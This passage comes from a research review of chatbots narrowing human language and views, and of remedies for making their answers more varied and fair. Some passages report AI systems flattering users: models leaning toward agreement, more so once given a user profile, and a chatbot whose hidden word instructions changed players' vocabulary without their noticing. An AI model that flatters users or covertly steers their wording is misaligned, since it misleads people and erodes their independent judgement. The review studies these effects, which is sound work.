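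They also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot in an experiment. The chatbot had hidden instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23%. Only 15 players had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

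The experiment shows that a chatbot can change people's words within minutes, but not that the change lasts for months. The changes in podcast speech lasted much longer, but it's unclear how speakers picked up the words. A host might pick up "meticulous" from ChatGPT, from an article written with it, or from another podcaster. Some hosts may also have prepared with ChatGPT's help and remembered its wording. People who host or appear on English-language podcasts also aren't typical of the public.

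Any of these routes would be enough for the second link of a feedback loop, since people's own language moved toward the chatbot's. It is less clear whether their speech also became more uniform. Words that GPT models avoid didn't become rarer, so speakers may have added a few words without losing others. Picking up a word is also a much smaller step than changing an opinion about the main street.

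The decline of "delve" also suggests that a chatbot's habits need not keep growing once people adopt them. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word when it became known as a sign of AI writing. Newer GPT models also use it much less. But "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, have remained more common than expected. People would probably find a slight political leaning even harder to notice than a word.

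### Changes in written English

In writing, researchers often can't tell whether people have adopted a chatbot's words or pasted them in. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) compared about 30,000 online news articles from 2018 with a similar number from 2024. It counted stylistic words that Kobak and colleagues had identified in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, where the words suddenly became more common after language models appeared.

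In the news articles, the share of these words rose by about half, from 0.23% to 0.35%. This increase was far larger than the difference between random halves of the same year's articles. But the study compares only two years, so it can't show whether the rise began with ChatGPT.

Fitterer and colleagues found no drop in the variety of vocabulary, though they had expected one. Two of their three measures barely changed, and the third showed more variety in 2024. But all three count how many different words appear within each article, so they don't show whether articles are becoming more alike. If every journalist used the same rich vocabulary, each article would still score well. Researchers would have to compare articles with one another, as they do with chatbots' answers.

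### How much of the web AI writes

Chatbot text on the web can also enter the training data of later models without changing anyone's language, as in model collapse. Three recent studies used AI-text detectors to estimate how much of the web's text is AI-generated. Their figures differ mainly because they counted different pages in different ways.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used only English-language pages from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published English-language websites from the Internet Archive.

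| Study | Pages | Share written or edited with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, newly published by mid-2025 | About 35% |

The first two rows cover the whole web at a given time, including pages that are many years old, and the last two cover newer pages. The "over a third" figure may not apply to all new pages because, according to Pew Research Center's notes on method, only about 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages aren't a random selection.

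The gap between 24% and 10% is harder to explain, because both studies used a detector called Open Pangram. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages it flagged. Visokay and colleagues also used a second detector for English pages, estimated how often each detector missed AI text or wrongly flagged human text, and corrected for both errors. They also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. These choices probably account for most of the gap. Language can't explain it, since Visokay and colleagues found AI text to be more common in English than in other languages. They give their estimate a margin of less than one percentage point either way, but the choice of method evidently changes the estimate by far more.

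They also found that growth in AI text has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 since then. AI text appears on 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, compared with 11.6% on the most connected sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. A company that favours well-known sites for its training data would therefore take in less AI text than the overall figure suggests.

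### What AI text does to the web

Dolezal and colleagues also examined whether AI is making the web more uniform. Across 33 months, pages were more similar in meaning in months when more of them contained AI text. The average similarity was 0.070 between two AI pages and 0.053 between two other pages. The first figure is 33% higher, but both are close to zero, as expected for random pages about unrelated things.

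AI pages were also much more positive in tone, with an average score of 0.70 compared with 0.34 for the rest. This resembles the change in tone that Meta saw when it trained on hearts. Of the American adults surveyed, 83% leaned towards agreeing that AI was replacing individual writing styles with a generic voice, but the researchers found no significant link between the amount of AI text and either similarity of style or factual errors.

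These comparisons don't prove that AI caused the changes. The share of AI text rose over the period, so anything else that rose at the same time would be correlated with it. AI pages may also be more alike because people use AI for particular kinds of page. If they use it mostly for advertisements, for example, the pages will be similar and cheerful because advertisements are.

Some traces of AI style have already stopped spreading. Bestvater and colleagues counted words typical of AI, such as "pivotal" and "tapestry", on pages published after ChatGPT's release. These words rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 a year later, and were still at 26 in early 2026. Meanwhile, the share of .com pages that the detector flagged more than doubled, from 3.8% to 9.4%. Newer models probably use these words less, as happened with "delve". A list of telltale words from 2023 will therefore miss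 more and more AI text.

This AI text is relevant to the loop's third link, the collection of training data. But the share of AI text in training data may not match the quarter found for web pages, because developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages, give some sources more weight than others, and add books and other material. The web studies also count pages rather than words, and they count a page as AI text even if a person wrote it and a chatbot only edited it.

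### What only the companies can check

None of these studies observed the fourth link, the training of the next model. Outsiders also can't follow the same people through several years of updates. Hicke and Tomlinson could study Copilot users because they did the work at Microsoft, and Microsoft can't release those conversations to other researchers.

Qiu and colleagues propose that outsiders use a browser extension to change a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen users. This would test how the replies affect people, but not what happens when a company trains on those people's later messages.

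The companies could do much more with their existing data. For example, OpenAI could use its A/B tests to find out whether people write about a narrower range of topics with a new version of its chatbot than with the old one. News events and new users would affect both groups about equally. To find out whether user data caused any narrowing, OpenAI would need a third group using a copy of the new version trained without the latest chats and ratings.

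## Trials of remedies: ways to keep answers varied

Companies and users can try to make chatbots' answers more varied without first settling whether a feedback loop exists. But they need to decide whether they want varied wording, varied ideas or fair coverage of viewpoints. If ten residents each get a different argument for closing the main street, the ideas vary, but the coverage isn't fair because nobody hears the shopkeepers' case against it.

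### Turning up the randomness

The easiest remedy is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, but if it is too high, the model writes nonsense. Min-p sampling tries to prevent this by excluding any word whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely word's. With the fraction at 0.1, the cutoff is 5% when the most likely word has a probability of 50%, but only 0.4% when it has a probability of 4%. This gives the model more freedom where many words would fit.

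Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method called min-p in the Artificial Hivemind study. It made near-identical answers rarer, but 61% of answer pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues first concluded that lasting solutions had to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one method's failure is weak evidence about other methods, especially as min-p may not increase variety at all. Min-p's inventors ran two studies in which people rated quality and variety, but a re-analysis found no advantage over standard sampling in either study. Jiang and colleagues' revised paper treats training as one part of a wider solution, but still argues that sampling settings leave too much of the work to users.

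High temperatures alone can reduce the number of distinct answers of acceptable quality. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, using a score that roughly counts the distinct answers in a set and ignores any clearly below the model's usual quality. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3, with each choice limited to the ten most likely words, increased the score for everyday chat requests from 2.4 to 3.3 but lowered the score for stories from 5.3 to 3.1. At a temperature of 5, the story score was 0.3, presumably because hardly any stories were good enough to count.

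Yun, An and colleagues also found in *The Price of Format* that answers stay similar at high temperatures. They trace part of the problem to the fixed template that marks who is speaking in a chat. Many users can't raise the temperature anyway, because Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 don't allow it when they reason before answering.

### Asking for different ideas

Rewording the prompt works better. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about" a topic, using 12 topics and 15 models. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to work out what most models would say and then do something else. Their main measure, effective rank, is roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers' embeddings vary. The poet prompt raised it from 17.4 to 28.9 for a typical model's answers, and from 43.7 to 120.2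 for all the models' answers together. Longer answers can't explain this, since the rewording with the largest gain produced the shortest answers.

The evidence that the models produced more ideas is much weaker. When Claude sorted the answers by their core idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers it could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that chance could easily explain. The share of answers Claude couldn't classify also roughly doubled, to between 39% and 45%. Some of those may contain new ideas, and others may just be oddly worded. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were any good. Still, the remedy takes little effort, since a company could add such an instruction to its system prompt without users having to do anything.

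In verbalized sampling, the user asks a model for five responses at once, each with a probability, and can request only unlikely ones, such as those below 10%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues designed the method to recover the variety that a model had after pretraining. They attribute much of the narrowing to raters' preference for familiar text. They reason that when a model is asked for one joke, its most typical reply is a particular joke, but when it is asked for a range of jokes, its most typical reply is a range like the one in the training documents.

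In one test, a model had to continue a story that began "Without a goodbye". When asked directly, it kept writing about a woman called Elara who had vanished from her partner's bed. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend's farewell email, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

People noticed the difference too. For each kind of writing, 30 people rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

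| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list gave nearly all of the benefit, so the probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports mixed results for verbalized sampling on simple questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers, its coverage score was 92.8% with a plain request for many answers and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. A small Llama model did slightly better with verbalized sampling. Geng and colleagues found that on newer models, plain lists often beat every earlier method they tried, including verbalized sampling. The main benefit probably comes from having earlier answers in the model's context, which makes it less likely to repeat them.

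Both kinds of list have drawbacks. The model has to write five answers for someone who may want only one, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that quality fell somewhat, though less in larger models. Verbalized sampling is also meant to reproduce the mix of ideas in the training documents, which may not be fair. If most web pages about main streets favour closing them, most of the listed arguments may too. A list mainly helps the person who reads all of it. If every resident gets a similar list and uses the first item, the town as a whole gains little.

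### Letting dice decide

Geng and colleagues' own method, Gacha Decoding, gets its randomness from outside the model. To write a story about a dog, the model works like this:

1. It decides which choices will shape the story, such as the setting and the narrator.
2. It lists options for the first choice, perhaps a modern suburb or historical Japan, and a random number generator picks one.
3. It lists options for the next choice that suit the first, the generator picks again, and so on.
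4. It drafts several plans that combine all the choices, the generator picks one, and the model writes the story.

On everyday requests to Claude Opus 4.8, about 55 answers from the method were as varied as 256 from plain lists, and about 12 were as varied as 256 from verbalized sampling. When the model, rather than the dice, picked from its options, the variety score fell from 10.6 to 5.3, because the model favoured options near the middle of each list.

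This is the best evidence among the prompting methods that ideas can vary as well as wording, since the stories differed in features such as setting, tone and narrator. But a story with five choices takes eight steps instead of one. Choosing at random is also unsuitable for advising someone about a rash, or for deciding which residents hear about a closure's effect on trade.

### Asking several companies' chatbots

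A simpler remedy is to ask ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question, though their answers overlap, which limits how much this helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* proposes a router, a program that picks a model for each question, because no one model gives the most varied answers to every question.

Consulting rival chatbots is most useful where companies have trained them to behave differently. A voter who asked both Grok and GPT about the 2026 midterms would usually have got two different recommendations. A second chatbot may also catch the first one's mistakes. However, a study of preference data found that asking one chatbot to vary its answers may produce a wider range of values than asking many chatbots the same question.

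### Giving raters a real choice

Preference training can teach a model only about differences that raters get to see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular replies, nobody can choose a religious one, and the company never learns that anyone wanted it.

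The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests such as travel tips and help with writing, people chose between replies that reflected different values. One set of replies contrasted religion and tradition with secular reason, and another contrasted economic and physical security with self-expression. Choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, almost all their answers leaned towards secular reason and self-expression. Answers in that range matched only 41% of people's preferences.

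The remedy was a short prompt: "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." With this prompt, the share of four-reply sets that included a reply reflecting traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share that included one reflecting security rose from 30% to 53%. The prompt improves the coverage of viewpoints without naming any particular values.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then tested whether models could learn more from the varied replies. They used questions from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people compared answers from 21 models. An AI judge chose whichever reply better reflected a particular value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices. After training on the 21 models' original replies, a model expressed the value better than its untrained version about half the time, no better than chance. After training on deliberately varied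 replies from a single model, it did so about 70% to 90% of the time.

The same AI judge both picked the training replies and scored the results, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But the judge was the same for every version of the data, and the gap is large. The experiment shows that varied options make values learnable, but not what a chatbot would say after learning from a whole population with conflicting values.

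Meta also released a dataset built this way, called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons aren't in English. PRISM has about 27,000, almost all in English. Such data is expensive. Meta's contractor paid raters $28 to $90 an hour, while thumbs-ups are free. The varied options may help explain why Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker preference for agreement in this dataset than in Chatbot Arena's, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to be sure.

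### One reward or several

Even excellent data won't keep answers varied if a company reduces it all to one score. The chatbot can still give an answer 99% of the time when only 55% of people prefer it. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues proposed an alternative in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). Their method trains a separate reward model for each group that disagrees, then trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group is least satisfied.

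Suppose 80% of raters are cyclists and 20% are shopkeepers. Each group gives a score of 1 to a reply that takes its own side, 0 to a reply that takes the other side, and 0.7 to a balanced reply. The cyclists' favourite has the higher average score, 0.8 against 0.7 for the balanced reply. But it scores 0 with the shopkeepers, while the balanced reply scores 0.7 with both groups, so the balanced reply wins under the new rule.

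Separate rewards can make coverage fairer without making answers more varied, because everyone in town still gets the same answer. The method also gives a small group as much weight as a large one, which protects minorities but could give extremists a lot of influence. Someone has to decide which groups count, or trust a program to find them in the data.

### Rewarding variety itself

Companies can also reward a model for giving answers that differ from one another. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. One, DARLING, has the model write a group of answers, sorts them by meaning, and multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that express a different idea.

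Suppose a model writes eight metaphors about time, of which six use a river, one a thief and one a glacier. Each river metaphor differs from two of the other seven, so with a quality score of 0.9 its reward is 0.9 × 2/7, or 0.26. The thief metaphor differs from all seven, so with a quality score of 0.6 its reward is 0.6. Ordinary preference training would favour the river. This method gives the thief a higher reward, but that advantage disappears once thief metaphors become common.

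Albalak and colleagues argue that this still teaches a model to repeat particular successes, which is the opposite of creativity. They instead train a second model to write short advice for each request, without changing the model that answers. They reward the second model when its advice leads to answers that are good, different from one another and different from the usual ones.

With the new method, an average of 22.8 out of 64 answers to each request were good, new and distinct from one another, compared with 16.4 and 7.6 for two methods that train the answering model directly. The test favours the new method somewhat, because "new" means far from the usual answers, and only the new method's reward included that distance. More impressively, the advice also worked on four leading commercial models that were not used in training. With it, they gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers,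 with slightly higher quality scores. The method requires training a second model and generating extra text for every answer.

Companies have their own reason to preserve some kinds of variety, because a model improves through reinforcement learning by trying different solutions, and progress stalls when its attempts all look alike. *PRISM* (2026), a training method that shares its name with the dataset, therefore keeps solutions to maths and coding problems varied. Companies have less of this incentive to preserve a range of political or moral views.

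Rewards for variety don't ensure fair coverage either. DARLING's formula gives a bonus to any rare idea, whether it's a neglected local concern or a conspiracy theory about the council, so separating the two depends on the quality score. Avoiding direct training on user signals, as Meta did with its characters, removes one pressure on the answers but doesn't add new ideas.

### Asking the public to set the rules

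Companies can also ask the public how a chatbot should behave, instead of inferring it from ratings. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a trial with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four replies to each of up to 20 sensitive requests and explained their choices. OpenAI had designed three of the four replies to reflect different opinions about the best answer.

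OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models. The model's rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably affected how the model interpreted the rules, so some of the agreement may reflect people's influence on the model rather than their approval of the rules.

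OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals as changes to the Model Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't report a test comparing ChatGPT's answers before and after the changes. It also focused on preferences that the participants shared, and didn't ask them afterwards whether the proposed rules matched what they meant. The project can make the rules fairer, but it didn't test whether answers become more varied.

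In a follow-up called *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 contested requests. The same participants wrote or rated most of the criteria. The full version keeps criteria that conflict, while a shorter one keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria for each request. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one criterion that the chatbot should give relevant Islamic context and another that it should avoid religious commentary unless the user wants it. The shorter version includes neither of these criteria.

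Scores based on the criteria matched a typical person's choice between two new answers a little over 60% of the time, and matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants, and they present both versions as tools for measuring models. Using the short version as a training reward could lose the same minority views that an ordinary reward model loses.

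In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own. The two sets of principles overlapped by about half. The public's model showed less social bias on a standard test, but the two models were about equally helpful and good at maths, and had similar political leanings. Public input can therefore change a model's behaviour without changing its politics, but the experiment didn't measure how varied the models' answers were.

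### A different chatbot for everyone

Personalisation instead lets answers differ from user to user. There is a good case for this, since people in every country that Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed wanted different things, and OpenAI accepts that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone. With personalisation, a grieving believer and a grieving atheist can each get a reply that comforts them, and a poet can ask for startling images while a novice asks for plain ones. Making answers depend more on the user also means that fewer people will get the same phrases and mistakes.

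But a chatbot that knows its user may agree with them more, as models did when Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave them a short user profile. The many small echo chambers that Qiu and colleagues warn about could then replace one shared echo chamber, even if full lock-in is harder with a single user.

Personalised chatbots could score well on ordinary measures of variety even if each user hears only the arguments they already like. Suppose there are two good arguments for closing a town's main street and two against. If a chatbot gives a cyclist the two in favour and a shopkeeper the two against, researchers who compare the answers will find no overlap between them and all four arguments covered, although the chatbot has shown neither resident the other side.

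A chatbot can adapt its language, length and examples to each user with little risk. It can also give the shopkeeper more detail on the trade figures and the cyclist more detail on the accident figures, as long as it gives both of them all four arguments. Personalising its verdicts is much riskier. OpenAI has suggested a middle course, in which a company offers several defaults that reflect different values. Users could see which default they had chosen, which they can't do with a hidden profile, but many would probably choose the one that agreed with them.

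A useful trial would randomly assign people to spend several months with a standard chatbot, one that personalises its style, or one that personalises its verdicts. Researchers could then ask the cyclists and shopkeepers to make each other's case.
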